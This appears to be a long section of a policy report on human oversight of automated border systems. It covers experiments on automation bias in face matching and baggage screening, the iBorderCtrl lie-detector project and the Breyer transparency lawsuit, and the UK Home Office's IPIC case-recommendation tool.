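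A second test compared 27 officers with 38 students on pairs of photographs, some of them taken two years apart. The officers took much longer but were not significantly more accurate overall. On a standard face-matching test, 30 officers averaged 79 per cent, against 81 per cent for the general population. Years in the job made no difference in any of the three tests. White and colleagues point out that officers rarely learn whether they were right, which is also a problem for the units that screen airline passengers. But some officers made no errors while others scored below 70 per cent, so choosing people who are good at the task would help more than waiting for them to gain experience.

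In one study, however, German passport officers did better than novices, although officers who had served longer did worse (cited in Mueller, Hancock and colleagues, 2024, *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches*).

Searching a database for a face is harder than comparing two faces. To find duplicate passport applications, software returns a list of similar faces and an officer decides whether any of them is the applicant. *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* (2015) reports experiments on this task that used real application photographs. Untrained people got more than half of the decisions wrong, and passport officers who checked an average of 60 such lists a day did no better.

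### What a displayed answer does to judgment

An officer who reviews a machine's match usually sees its answer before forming her own opinion. *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition* (Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin, 2020) measured how this affects people's judgment. The researchers recruited 376 volunteers in Maryland and analysed the answers of 343, who each rated twelve difficult pairs of faces. One group saw only the faces. The other groups also saw a label, "same person" or "different people", which the researchers attributed to a computer or a human. Half of the people in these groups saw a given pair with one label and half with the other, so the labels gave no evidence of the right answer.

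| Label shown | Different people judged the same | Same person judged the same |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19% | 70% |
| "Same person" | 25% | 72% |
| "Different people" | 17% | 66% |

Howard and colleagues used signal detection theory to work out how the label biased people's answers. It changed how much resemblance people needed before they said "same". It did not make them worse at telling the pairs apart, as it would have if they had looked less carefully. Telling officers to concentrate would therefore do little against this bias, and hiding the machine's answer until an officer has decided looks more promising. It made no difference whether people were told the label came from a human or a computer, even though more people said they distrusted other humans at this task than said they distrusted computers.

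*Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching* (2018) reports that people were generally less accurate when the system gave a wrong label than when it could not decide. People may also rely more on the machine when images are difficult. *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions* (Barragan, Howard and colleagues, 2022) found that the algorithm's decisions influenced people more when the faces wore masks.

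The obvious remedy is to have people judge first and then show them the machine's answer. Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025), in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, used this order with 129 people in the United States. Each participant saw 78 pairs of faces for two, five or ten seconds. For each pair, they gave an answer, saw the answer of a simulated recognition system and then gave a final answer. The researchers told everyone, truthfully, that the system was right 92.3 per cent of the time.

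With the system's help, people's accuracy rose from 65.3 per cent to 78.9 per cent. They switched to its answer 1,513 times when it was right and 138 times when it was wrong. But they would have scored 92.3 per cent by always copying it, and most of their remaining errors were on pairs that the system had got right.

Oversight was needed on the pairs that the system got wrong, and on those pairs people who had guessed correctly gave up their answer far more readily than people who had been certain. The experiment may exaggerate this effect because the faces had already vanished when the system's answer appeared, whereas a border guard can look at the passport again. Shorter viewing times did not significantly increase how often people accepted wrong answers, but the system made only two errors at each viewing time, too few to settle the question.

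Having officers judge before they see the machine's answer also allows the log to include both their first and final answers. A supervisor can then count how often an officer changes her mind and in which direction. Nobody can tell from the final answer alone whether she agreed with the machine or simply deferred to it.

### When impostors and bombs are rare

In most experiments, half the pairs of faces show two different people, but hardly any travellers carry somebody else's passport. People tend to miss things more often when they are rare. Mueller and colleagues cite an experiment in which participants missed a quarter of the mismatched pairs when these made up half of all pairs, and nearly half of them when they made up a tenth.

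In one set of experiments, 110 Londoners judged whether 160 pairs of faces matched, first alone and then with a recognition system that made no errors on these faces. Only 16 pairs showed different people. Participants knew that the system had been over 99.9 per cent accurate in earlier tests, but none judged every pair correctly. About half saw only the word "match" or "mismatch", and they soon became more inclined to say "match". Those who saw a similarity score instead were more cautious about borderline pairs.

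The evidence on whether rare mismatches reduce accuracy is mixed. Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*, had 78 people judge three blocks of 40 pairs with AI advice. Mismatches, or pairs showing different people, made up 50, 10 or 5 per cent of the pairs, and this rate had no significant effect on accuracy. However, the two rarer conditions contained only four and two mismatches, so the experiment could easily have missed a real effect. Participants did tend to answer "match" more often when mismatches were rare, as in the London experiments. That shift is well supported, but it is still uncertain how many more impostors people miss because of it.

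Similarity scores do not reliably protect against the AI's errors either. In another experiment by Kokje and colleagues, with 75 people, adding a score to the AI's verdict raised accuracy by about one percentage point. The gain came from pairs the AI had judged correctly, and the score did not help people notice the AI's mistakes.

Explosives in cabin baggage are presumably even rarer than false passports. *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage* (2019) describes software that marks the X-ray image of a bag that may contain explosive material. The security officer, or screener, then decides what to do. With such software, airports can let passengers keep laptops in their bags, which shortens the queue but makes the images harder to read.

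Baggage screeners may trust the software too little. *Automation reliability, human–machine system performance, and operator compliance* (Huegli, 2021) summarises a study with professional screeners and describes the "cry-wolf effect", in which operators who get many false alarms start to ignore them. Suppose one bag in 100,000 contains explosives and the software wrongly marks 2 per cent of the harmless ones. A screener then faces about 2,000 false alarms for every real one. If she dismisses them all, she will be right about 1,999 times out of 2,000, and will conclude from daily experience that she is good at her job.

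This helps to predict which way officers will err. A face-matching gate's matches are usually right, so officers will tend to accept them, even wrong ones. Watchlist and passenger-data hits, like explosives alarms, are mostly wrong, so officers reviewing them are more likely to dismiss a real one. Warning officers about automation bias addresses only their tendency to accept wrong matches, and could make them dismiss more real hits.

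One way to avoid the cry-wolf effect is to take the decision away from the screener. *Automation in airport security X-ray screening of cabin baggage* (2018) compared screening without automation, with alarms that the officer resolves on screen, and with alarms that are final. Final alarms gave the best detection overall but slightly more false alarms. Screeners with less than a year's experience benefited substantially from the software. Less human discretion made this check safer, and a false alarm presumably leads to a bag search for an innocent passenger. If watchlist hits were final, some innocent people would miss their flight or lose their freedom, so the result does not apply to watchlists.

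### Combining separate judgments

An agency can also collect the officer's and the machine's answers separately and combine them with a formula. Phillips, Jeckeln and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking the power of partnership*, did this with data from two older tests, one from 2015 with 73 participants and one from 2018 with 184. Both tests included professional forensic face examiners and students. The researchers converted the machine's similarity scores to the scale on which people had rated each pair of faces, then averaged the two.

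The researchers measured accuracy as the chance that a randomly chosen pair of images showing one person gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen pair showing two people. A score of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect.

| Average accuracy | 2015 test | 2018 test |
|---|---|---|
| Machine alone | 0.947 | 0.958 |
| Every person averaged with the machine | 0.962 | 0.944 |
| Only people close enough to the machine averaged with it | 0.969 | 0.975 |
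| Two people, paired at random | 0.946 | 0.874 |
| Two people, paired as well as possible | 0.973 | 0.961 |

Averaging helped when the person and the machine were about equally good. A person could be up to 0.092 worse than the machine in the 2015 test, or up to 0.188 worse in the 2018 test, and still improve the result. Beyond those limits, the human contribution usually made the result worse, so the selective method used the machine's answer alone. In the 2018 test, averaging everybody with the machine gave a lower mean than the machine alone.

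The figures for selective averaging somewhat overstate its benefit, because the researchers chose each limit on the same data they used to measure that benefit. An agency would also have to know how accurate each officer is, and few would know this without testing them.

Human pairs gained from the same effect, which supports the AI Act's two-person check in principle. But if both people see the machine's answer before they judge, it may bias them in the same direction.

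The machines in these two tests date from 2015 and 2017 and are now outdated. Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026), in *Detection of false positives by human reviewers*, report that modern systems, given typical government photographs, miss fewer than 1 per cent of true matches at a setting where they wrongly match fewer than one in a million pairs of different people. Hardly any officer comes close to that accuracy on ordinary photographs, so averaging every machine answer with a person's would now probably do more harm than good. The officer's remaining task is to catch the machine's few errors.

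### The errors that good machines make

Edakoth and colleagues tested this ability with funding from the US Department of Homeland Security. For each of four commercial algorithms, they found pairs of different people whom the algorithm confused at looser or stricter security settings. A stricter setting requires a higher similarity score for a match. Then 801 volunteers with no training in face comparison each judged nine wrong matches and three true ones from one algorithm, without seeing its answer.

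The volunteers wrongly accepted 8.5 per cent of the false matches from the loosest setting and 21 per cent of those from the strictest. The few false matches that a strict algorithm still makes involve people who look very similar to both humans and software.

Strict settings still let fewer wrong matches through, even though reviewers catch a smaller share of them, because far fewer reach the reviewers. Out of a million comparisons between different people, an algorithm set to a false-match rate of one in 1,000 produces about 1,000 wrong matches, of which reviewers would let through roughly 90. At one in 100,000, it produces ten, and they would let through about two. An agency should therefore choose the strict setting if it can handle sending more genuine travellers to a manual check, but it should not count on reviewers to catch nearly all the remaining errors.

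At the strictest setting, reviewers' error rates also varied almost twofold between the four algorithms, although the algorithms themselves were about equally accurate. Border forces could consider reviewers' error rates when choosing a supplier, since suppliers' own accuracy figures do not include them.

The same volunteers also rejected a third of the true matches. That rate would be lower for ordinary travellers, because these were the hardest true matches, and the large number of false pairs may have made people suspicious. Still, stopping four out of five wrong matches is less impressive if the reviewer also turns away many correctly matched travellers.

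### Does an oversight rule make things worse?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), the American scholar Ben Green argued that people mostly can't recognise and correct an algorithm's mistakes, as oversight policies require. As a result, he argued, these policies legitimise algorithms that governments should not be using. An official can defend a dubious tool by saying that a human makes the final decision, and when something goes wrong, that human is blamed instead of the agency that bought the tool or the company that sold it. Green would require agencies to first justify using the algorithm, and then show evidence that the proposed oversight works, before they may use it.

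The experiments only partly support his first claim. In Edakoth and colleagues' study, untrained people who had not seen the machine's answer caught about four-fifths of the hardest wrong matches. But in Howard's and Hua's experiments, an answer on a screen easily swayed the volunteers, and many officers see such an answer when they work.

His argument is stronger when applied to discrimination. The hiring and lending professionals in the European Commission's experiment were no more likely to follow a fair system than a biased one. A careful person might see whether two faces match, but there is usually no correct answer against which to check the rejection of a job applicant. Risk scores for travellers are much more like hiring decisions than face matching.

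Green's critics can reply that bad results come from bad arrangements, and that better ones are available. The evidence for the various improvements is uneven:

- Selection has the most support. Accuracy varies widely between people, and in Kokje and colleagues' first experiment 30 of 94 participants working without AI scored higher than the AI. Selection has its own risk, however. *Diverse types of expertise in facial recognition* (2023) found that people with an exceptional natural talent for faces decide quickly and confidently and lean towards "same person", the error that convicts innocent people. Trained forensic examiners reached similar accuracy with slower, more careful decisions.
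- Training depends on its content. Nearly all the Sydney officers had taken a short course on comparing faces feature by feature, and it apparently had no effect. White and colleagues consider training with feedback on each answer more promising, though the gains are modest.
- Screen design matters, sometimes in unexpected ways. Naser, Tessitore and colleagues (2026), in *Testing the effects of presentation modality and presence of similarity percentages*, gave 180 untrained people a copy of the layout that Italian police use to search for suspects. When the person they were looking for was not among the 50 faces, participants wrongly picked somebody less often if they saw the faces in larger groups than if they saw them four at a time or singly. Police operators can choose between two of these layouts themselves.
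- Separate first judgments help most when the agency combines them by a fixed rule. In Hua and colleagues' experiment people judged first but could then overrule the machine as they liked, and they did worse than the machine alone.

These improvements are evidence against the claim that people cannot oversee machines. But they don't refute Green's other point, because an agency can comply with a law that requires only a human in the process without adopting any of them. Better reviewers also can't fix a tool like ICE's detention score, which had stopped measuring risk.

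### How to test whether oversight works

Green and his critics should be able to agree that an agency should test its reviewers. The AI Act does not clearly require this. Under Article 14, the provider must enable overseers "to remain aware" of their tendency to rely too much on the system, and an inspector might accept a slide in a training course as sufficient. Yet according to Kokje and colleagues, people in one experiment followed a machine's labels even after the researchers had told them to ignore the labels.

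Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, compare two ways of checking compliance. An inspector can use a checklist to confirm that the system has a stop button and that staff have been trained and warned about automation bias. This is cheap, but an office can pass even if its overseers catch no errors. Alternatively, the agency can run an experiment in which its own staff work with the system and researchers count how many errors the staff notice. This measures what the law is meant to achieve, but it costs money and requires expertise in study design, and the results may not apply well to a different office or system. Langer and colleagues suggest starting with the checklist and adding an experiment if the result is unclear. For systems that can lead to detention or refusal of entry, it would be more sensible to require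 the experiment from the start.

A test of how well an officer oversees the machine needs at least two measures: the share of the machine's errors that the officer stops and the share of its correct results that the officer overturns. If the test measured only the first, an officer who rejected every match would get a perfect score. If it measured only overall accuracy, the agency might conclude that it should remove the officer, because a very accurate machine will usually do better alone than with an officer. Gaube and colleagues distinguish three increasingly demanding aims for oversight: taking over when the system fails, detecting its errors, and performing better together than either the human or the system would alone. An agency should say in advance which of these it expects, so that it can't later pick whichever one fits its results.

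Suppose a border force plants 100 wrong matches in its officers' normal work and they catch 79. Their true catch rate is then probably between about 70 and 86 per cent, which is precise enough to judge the arrangement as a whole, but not any single officer. An officer who catches eight of ten planted matches could have a true rate anywhere from 44 to 97 per cent, so a supervisor who disciplined officers on such results would often punish them for bad luck.

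The planted errors also have to be rare, or officers will become more alert than they normally are. If one check in every 500 contained a planted error and ten officers each did 500 checks a day, the force would collect its 100 results in ten working days. Airports already use this method for baggage, inserting artificial images of weapons and bombs into X-rays of real bags. The force should repeat the test when it replaces its algorithm, because a new one may make errors that are harder for people to see.

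Testing officers at work would also capture much of what laboratories leave out. Volunteers usually judge good photographs for a small payment, and nobody misses a flight if they are wrong. They face no queue and can't question a traveller or ask for a second document. These differences could make a real officer either worse or better than a volunteer. The newest studies do little to settle this, since Edakoth, Hua, Kokje and Naser all tested members of the public. A laboratory also can't show whether managers support an officer who keeps overruling the system, or whether anyone corrects the record so that the same traveller is not stopped again.

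Testers can plant errors in face and baggage checks because they know the right answer, but no one knows in advance whether a visa applicant will overstay. An agency could put a factual mistake, such as another person's criminal record, into an invented visa file and see whether the caseworker notices it before accepting or rejecting the software's recommendation. To learn whether the software's predictions were wrong, the agency would have to admit a random sample of the people it would otherwise refuse and count how many went home on time.

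## The iBorderCtrl lie detector and the lawsuit over its documents

From 2016 to 2019 the EU funded iBorderCtrl, a research project whose system included an automated lie detector for people travelling to the EU. Such a detector is as hard to test as a prediction of who will overstay, because border officers rarely learn for certain whether a traveller's account of a trip was true. When a politician asked to see the project's ethical and legal assessments, the responsible agency refused in order to protect the developers' commercial interests.

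### An interview with an on-screen guard

The project ran from September 2016 to August 2019, with 13 partners in nine countries and a budget of €4.5 million, all from the EU, according to iBorderCtrl's *Intelligent Portable Control System Project Presentation*. The partners were companies, institutes, universities and police forces.

Travellers first registered their personal details, travel document and vehicle at home. An animated border-guard avatar, matched to their gender and language, then interviewed them on camera. Karathanasis's *EU iBorderCtrl*, a legal commentary, lists typical questions about the traveller's name, country of origin, length of stay, reason for travel and luggage. Software analysed small facial movements and scored how likely the answers were to be deceptive.

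The system combined this score with its other checks and sorted travellers by risk. At the border, an officer saw the result on a portable device. Travellers rated low-risk had a brief check of their documents and identity, and the others had a more detailed one. According to CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects, the original plan also provided for real-time lie detection while a human officer interviewed the traveller.

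*AI-controlled checks to boost security* (2019) reported that in January 2019 the project announced six months of trials at four land crossings in Greece, Latvia and Hungary. Border officers from the three countries advised on the design and evaluated the system.

### How accurate was it?

The official summary, CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 2*, describes "very interesting and promising results of individual modules" but gives no accuracy figure for any of them. The best-known figure comes from a laboratory test that the lie detector's developers published in 2018. About thirty volunteers acted out packing a suitcase and then answered the avatar's questions, some honestly and some under instructions to lie. The software was correct roughly three-quarters of the time.

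With so few people, the true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 55 to 90 per cent, if each volunteer counts as one result. The group was also much too small to show whether the software worked equally well for different nationalities or age groups, as it must at a border.

The pilots may not have tested real travellers. In court, the agency argued that only border guards and project staff could take part, while Breyer, the politician who sued it, said anyone could. The judges admitted his evidence on this point but did not settle the question. If the agency was right, nobody's entry to the EU depended on the score, which is ethically reassuring, but the pilots also provided little evidence of how the software would score a frightened or exhausted person with a lot to lose.

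### Can a face reveal a lie?

The score is meaningful only if lying changes a person's state of mind, for instance through fear or the effort of inventing a story. That state also has to show in the face in a way that ordinary nervousness does not, and the pattern has to be similar enough between people for software trained on one group to work on another. An honest traveller may be tense because she has missed a connection or had a bad experience with police, while a practised smuggler may be calm.

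ARTICLE 19, a free-expression organisation, calls the foundations of emotion recognition pseudoscientific in its statement *EU*. Psychological research gives critics considerable support. In 2003 Bella DePaulo and colleagues reviewed studies of the supposed signs of lying and found that many had little or no link to deception. In 2006 Charles Bond and DePaulo pooled about 200 studies and found that people could tell lies from truths 54 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

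The developers can answer that people's failure to detect lies doesn't prove there are no signs to find. Their software looks for combinations of tiny movements over short periods, which no observer could follow by eye. Such signs could exist in principle, and software does find patterns in medical images that doctors miss. But the medical patterns can be checked against a later diagnosis. A deception detector would need a comparable test on people who weren't in its training data, who came from many backgrounds and had real reasons to lie, and whose answers the researchers could verify. The test on thirty volunteers with an imaginary suitcase fell far short of this.

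### Why an officer cannot repair the score

An officer who doubts a face match can compare the photograph with the traveller, but she has no similar way to check a deception score. She can ask to see a hotel booking, but that tests the traveller's story, which she could do just as well without the score. If the booking is genuine, she still doesn't know whether the software made an error or the traveller lied about something else.

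The officer can't learn from experience whether the software works, either. Suppose that ten of every 1,000 travellers lie and the software is right three-quarters of the time for liars and honest people alike. It would flag about 255 people, of whom seven or eight would be liars. If it flagged 255 people at random, two or three would be liars. An officer who questioned 50 flagged travellers would therefore meet an average of 1.5 liars with the working software and 0.5 with random flagging. Even if she recognised every liar, she could not tell the difference after a few shifts. Each liar she caught would look like proof that the software works, and she would never hear about the ones it had missed.

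In Sterz and colleagues' terms, the officer has causal power without epistemic access. She can overrule the score but has no good reason to do so in one case rather than another. If the score doesn't measure anything valid, the best she can do is ignore it every time, which makes it useless.

The project's aims made this worse by presenting the machine as more objective than the officer. One aim was to reduce "subjective errors by human agents". AlgorithmWatch's *iBorderCtrl* criticises this aim as prone to automation bias. An officer who has been told that the software corrects her subjectivity will hesitate to overrule it based on her own impression of a traveller.

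### Breyer's request for the documents

In November 2018 Patrick Breyer, a German digital-rights activist and Pirate Party politician, asked for the documents on the project's authorisation and those its partners had written during the project. EU law gives the public a right to such documents, with exceptions, including one that protects commercial interests unless there is an overriding public interest in disclosure.

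The European Research Executive Agency (REA), which managed the grant, considered 15 documents. It withheld 11 in full, released three with passages blacked out, and noted that one was already public. It argued that disclosure could let competitors copy the partners' methods or exploit their weak points, deter investors, and damage reputations. Breyer sued in March 2019.

The General Court of the European Union's *Sentenza del Tribunale (Decima Sezione)* (2021), the judgment in case T-158/19, partly annulled the refusal. The judges had read the confidential versions themselves, and went through them one by one:

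| Documents | What the REA had to release | What it could keep secret |
|---|---|---|
| Ethics adviser's first report, report on profiling and stigmatisation, EU-wide legal review | General discussion of border policy, law and ethics | Assessment of the project's own tools and methods |
| Ethics adviser's CV and letter of acceptance | No valid reason given for refusing | Personal data, which Breyer had agreed to leave out |
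| Reports on requirements, system design and devices | Border procedures and descriptions of existing technology | Design of the system and choice of components |
| Two communication plans | Most plans for promoting the project | Strategy towards possible business partners |
| Quality plan and four progress reports | Nothing | Everything |

The Court left the REA to choose the exact passages. It also found that the agency had never ruled on Breyer's request for the authorisation documents and therefore had to deal with it.

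The General Court rejected some of the REA's reasons for withholding documents. The REA had refused to release the document on the ethics adviser, saying it contained ethical and legal evaluations, but the file held only a CV and an acceptance letter. The court also rejected the argument that ethical concerns about the project were themselves a trade secret, since anyone could deduce from the project's published aims that it would raise such concerns.

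Yet the material an outsider would need most stayed secret. The report on profiling discussed false positives and false negatives, but the Court treated the project-specific analysis as commercial know-how. The six-monthly progress reports described technical results against the project's own performance indicators. A reader could therefore learn which laws apply to automated lie detection in general, but not how the developers thought their lie detector complied with them or how well it was working.

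Commercial secrecy is a different obstacle from the secrecy agencies use to stop smugglers from adapting. The REA was protecting the partners from competitors, even though the public had paid for the whole project. Companies may not join research projects if rivals can read their designs, which is a reasonable argument for keeping source code and system architecture secret. It is a much weaker argument for withholding an error rate, which a supplier would have to give any sensible buyer anyway.

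### Public interest at the research stage

Breyer argued that the public should see even the commercially sensitive parts of the documents. He said that the project was publicly funded and ethically controversial, that scientists needed to test its claims, and that voters needed to debate the technology before governments bought it.

The REA replied that iBorderCtrl was research, not meant to produce a working system with real customers. The plan required travellers' consent, an independent adviser examined the ethics, and the agency maintained that the project had taken fundamental rights into account. The General Court largely accepted this. It noted that Breyer alleged no violation of the test participants' rights, so his real concern was possible future use. It agreed that the public has an interest in an informed debate on whether such technology is desirable and deserves public money.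 But it held that this debate could rely on the project's results, which the partners had to publish through scientific articles and summaries, subject to their legitimate interests.

The weakness of this reasoning is that the partners who hope to sell a technology have a large say in what they publish about it. The official list of public documents in CORDIS's *Intelligent Portable Border Control System* opens with a flyer, a communication report and the project's web portal. Waiting for results also delays the debate until the money has been spent. According to *EU project iBorderCtrl* (2021), the beneficiaries had been pushing for legal changes to allow the technology, and the Commission was funding a follow-up project with €8 million. The article relies on a document whose redacted passages someone had made legible.

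Breyer had done this himself with one of the communication plans and then published the plan online while the case was pending. The General Court held that the publication did not affect his right to a ruling, but ordered him to pay the extra costs it had caused.

He appealed on the public interest alone and no longer disputed that the remaining passages were commercially sensitive. On 7 September 2023 the EU's Court of Justice dismissed the appeal, case C-135/22 P, but corrected the lower court on two points, according to DeBandt's *Breyer Case*, a law firm's summary:

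- The right of EU institutions and governments to see a project's results does not satisfy the public's interest, because they have to keep what they learn confidential.
- A duty to respect fundamental rights does not create a presumption that the partners have done so, and so it can't justify refusing documents that would let people check.

Neither correction helped Breyer, because the Court of Justice considered both points additional to the main reasoning. It upheld the view that publishing the results would satisfy the public interest in possible future use. The correction on fundamental rights could still matter in later cases, since an agency can no longer answer a request for an ethics assessment by pointing out that ethics rules exist.

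By then the first judgment had forced the REA to release many documents in full or in part, and Patrick Breyer published them on the day of the appeal ruling, according to his *Breyer’s lawsuit forces EU to publish secret AI surveillance research*. On his case page, Breyer reads the ruling as allowing secrecy only for the "tools and technologies" developed in a project. That seems to understate what the REA could keep secret, because the General Court had also let it withhold the whole quality plan, including its division of responsibilities and its risk management.

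The grant agreement's confidentiality clause covered the three-year project and the following four years, so it expired at the end of August 2023, a week before the appeal ruling. The courts could not take this into account because they had to judge the refusal of January 2019. Anyone requesting the progress reports today could argue that circumstances have changed, and the REA would have to examine the request afresh. It could still rely on the exception for commercial interests, but it would have to explain what harm disclosing reports from 2017 and 2018 could do now.

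### High-risk, but not banned

The AI Act classifies lie detectors for border and migration authorities as high-risk, so a successor to iBorderCtrl would be legal if it met the Act's requirements for such systems. Once the postponed requirements apply, the provider would have to test the system and state its accuracy. This would be an improvement on iBorderCtrl, but the Act sets no minimum accuracy.

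Travellers might not be told that software is analysing their faces. Karathanasis points out that the draft Act exempted certain systems used to detect crimes from the duty to notify people, and finds it unclear how this would apply to a lie detector. The final Act exempts emotion recognition that the law permits for detecting, preventing or investigating crimes.

The Act bans AI that infers emotions at work and in education, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban therefore generally prevents a border force from using such software on its own guards, but not on travellers. Lawmakers justified the ban partly by citing the unreliability of these systems and the imbalance of power between employers and staff. Both reasons apply at least as strongly to a person asking to enter a country.

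ARTICLE 19 wants a complete ban on emotion recognition and says that identity-based profiling is already common at borders. EDRi's *European court supports transparency in risky EU border tech experiments* quotes the migration lawyer Petra Molnar, who calls for stricter governance of such experiments. A defender of the present law could reply that officers already judge travellers by their demeanour, and do it badly, so even slightly better software would help. A permanent ban might also discourage the research needed to find out whether software can do better.

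These arguments support allowing research, which a ban on operational use need not prevent. Officers' poor judgement of demeanour is a reason to rely on documents and verifiable facts, and a machine would repeat its own errors at every crossing point that used it. The usual argument for the high-risk class is that testing and human oversight can control a risky but useful system. But nobody has yet shown that lie detection is useful, and the officer cannot tell when the system is wrong. Until independent tests on realistic groups of travellers show otherwise, the case for banning operational use is stronger.

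## The UK Home Office's case-recommendation and asylum-summary tools

Caseworkers at the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, can at least check their software's output against a person's file, whereas border officers had nothing to check iBorderCtrl's deception score against. One of the Home Office's tools, Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC), recommends the next enforcement step against a migrant, such as preparing to remove them from the country. Two newer tools use a language model to summarise asylum interviews and answer questions about official policy on asylum seekers' home countries. The EU AI Act doesn't apply in Britain, and the Home Office's main assurance about all three tools is that a caseworker makes the decision.

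### What IPIC recommends

The Home Office first tried IPIC in 2016 with three "business rules" and has added more since 2019. Each rule includes or excludes people according to set conditions and recommends an action for those who remain. The conditions are secret, but a rule for removals might select people who have a valid passport and no pending appeal. The software does not learn from data, so on Brouwer's reading it would not count as AI under the EU AI Act.

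Most of what outsiders know about IPIC comes from heavily redacted staff manuals that the Home Office released after freedom of information requests. Privacy International's *Submissions to the Information Commissioner's Office* (2025), a London privacy charity's complaint to Britain's data-protection regulator (the ICO), compiles information from these manuals. IPIC has rules for preparing removals, for handling EU citizens whom the Home Office refused the right to stay after Brexit, for tracing people who have lost contact, and for cutting off services and benefits. The Home Office has also told inspectors that one set of rules covers "detention on reporting", or detaining people when they attend a routine appointment at a reporting centre.

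The rules can draw on nationality, travel history, criminal record, links to other people, markers of poor health or suicide risk, and data from electronic tags.

### Accepting and rejecting, click by click

A manager sets up a working group for one kind of action and assigns caseworkers to it. For removals, filters determine which cases come up first and can include or exclude particular nationalities and ages. The Home Office's equality assessment mentions using the filters to find people for charter flights.

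The caseworker then opens a case and sees tabs for personal details, documents, reporting status, barriers to removal, harm, family and vulnerability. The manual also instructs her to look at the main immigration databases. Under the rules for removals, her next click has these consequences:

| | Accept | Reject |
|---|---|---|
| Reason | None | One from a drop-down menu, with an optional comment |
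| Further work | Enter the action in the main casework system | Update other systems so that IPIC does not recommend the person again |
| Time to change the decision | 5 days | 20 days |

She can also put the case on hold, for instance to ask a manager. She has to give a reason for that too, so accepting the recommendation is the only choice she can make without explaining it.

Privacy International calls these differences "design nudges". If choosing a reason and updating the databases takes two minutes per rejection, a caseworker who gets 60 recommendations a day and rejects a third of them would spend 40 minutes a day on those steps. Accepting a recommendation also creates work, as the table shows, but that work is the enforcement action the caseworker's team exists to carry out.

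According to the manuals, caseworkers' reasons for rejecting recommendations help the Home Office find faults in its rules and data. That is sensible, but wrongly accepting a recommendation can also reveal a fault, and it can lead to someone's detention. Because caseworkers give no reasons for accepting recommendations, a reviewer can't tell whether they considered a recommendation carefully or accepted it automatically.

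The time limits are weaker evidence of a nudge, since having 20 days to reconsider a rejection doesn't make rejecting any harder. The short limit for acceptances may exist only so that work can begin. But staff have four times as long to undo a decision that spared someone as to undo one that exposed them to removal. In the manual for digital reporting, which lets people on immigration bail report online, staff may change an acceptance only if they made a mistake, a limit that doesn't apply to rejections.

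It is uncertain whether caseworkers defer to IPIC. The Home Office's evaluation of the pilot noted a higher acceptance rate than under earlier systems, but that could mean better recommendations or less scrutiny. It also found that users chose "not listed" disproportionately often as their reason for rejecting a recommendation, so the recorded reasons may be uninformative. In the laboratory, a displayed answer swayed people even when disagreeing took no extra work. The Home Office could test for deference by planting unsuitable recommendations and counting how many its staff reject.

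Caseworkers also get little help with difficult cases. To detain someone lawfully, the Home Office must weigh how soon it can remove them, what risk they pose and how vulnerable they are. The manuals tell staff to accept a recommendation only where appropriate, but do not explain how to weigh these factors.

A caseworker also cannot easily spot errors in the underlying records, because the databases she checks hold the same data that the rules use. Privacy International's *Automating the hostile environment* reports that Home Office records have listed thousands of people with wrong names, photographs or immigration status.

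### The complaint and the Home Office's answer

Privacy International filed its complaint on 18 August 2025, alleging that the Home Office gives migrants no meaningful information about the tools, has no clear legal basis for them and has not properly assessed their impact. It also argues that human review is so limited that some decisions may be solely automated. Privacy International's *PI alerts regulator about the use of algorithms by the UK Government* calls on the ICO to order the Home Office to stop using the tools or at least bring them within the law.

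The complaint also covers the Electronic Monitoring Review Tool, which the Home Office used in its quarterly reviews of migrants wearing GPS ankle tags. The tool calculated a "harm score" that set the minimum time a person had to wear the tag. It then recommended either keeping the tag or switching to a hand-held tracker that requires fingerprints several times a day.

The tool could not recommend ending the tracking, and the review forms had no standard text for it, although staff manuals told caseworkers to consider whether tracking was proportionate at all. In Sterz and colleagues' terms, caseworkers had little causal power over the outcome that mattered most to the wearer. The Home Office carried out 1,768 of these reviews in twelve weeks of 2023. It says it dropped the tool that August because it had too little evidence that the tool saved work, but it referred to an automated recommendation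 in a letter it sent in May 2024.

The Home Office had already defended IPIC in a dispute over Privacy International's freedom of information request. It said that IPIC makes no decisions, does no profiling and only recommends which case a caseworker should take up next. It also said that a person reviews every recommendation before any decision that would affect a migrant, and that it sets no targets for acceptances. The ICO accepted this account in its *Decision notice* (2024), but it was ruling only on whether the Home Office could withhold parts of the documents, not on whether IPIC complies with data-protection law. Even so, the complaint asks the ICO to reject a description it has already accepted.

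Organising work is a fair description of choosing whose travel documents to request first, but recommending someone for detention at their next appointment goes further. The claim that IPIC does not profile people is also doubtful. Fixed rules count as profiling if they use personal data to evaluate someone, and the borders inspector reported in 2021 that IPIC helped to assess how much harm immigration offenders posed.

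The Home Office withheld the details because people could use them to make their cases look low-priority. This is a fair reason for hiding the filters, particularly before a charter flight, but a poor one for not telling people after their detention that IPIC recommended it.

Computer Weekly's *ICO investigates lawfulness of algorithms used in immigration enforcement* reported that the ICO was looking into the complaint. By early December 2026, more than fifteen months after Privacy International filed it, the ICO appears not to have published a decision. Privacy International's earlier complaint about GPS tagging led to an enforcement notice and a formal warning to the Home Office, so another finding against the department is quite possible. But the ICO rarely imposes penalties. According to Good Law Project's *We're challenging the ICO for ignoring thousands of data complaints* (2026),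 the ICO received nearly 40,000 complaints in a year and issued two fines.

A recent case suggests that a finding against the Home Office might lead to a reprimand, a formal criticism that carries no fine. In October 2024 the Home Office launched Helios, a watchlist system for border officers, without a proper way to report wrong entries. In the first ten days staff sent 87 correction requests to a team that could no longer change the records. The Home Office also told staff to leave personal information out of their reports, which made it almost impossible to identify which record needed correcting. These failings could lead to people being wrongly held for extra checks, according to the ICO's *Home Office reprimanded after personal information failings at UK border* (2026). The ICO issued the reprimand almost 26 months after the launch.

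### When a caseworker's involvement is meaningful

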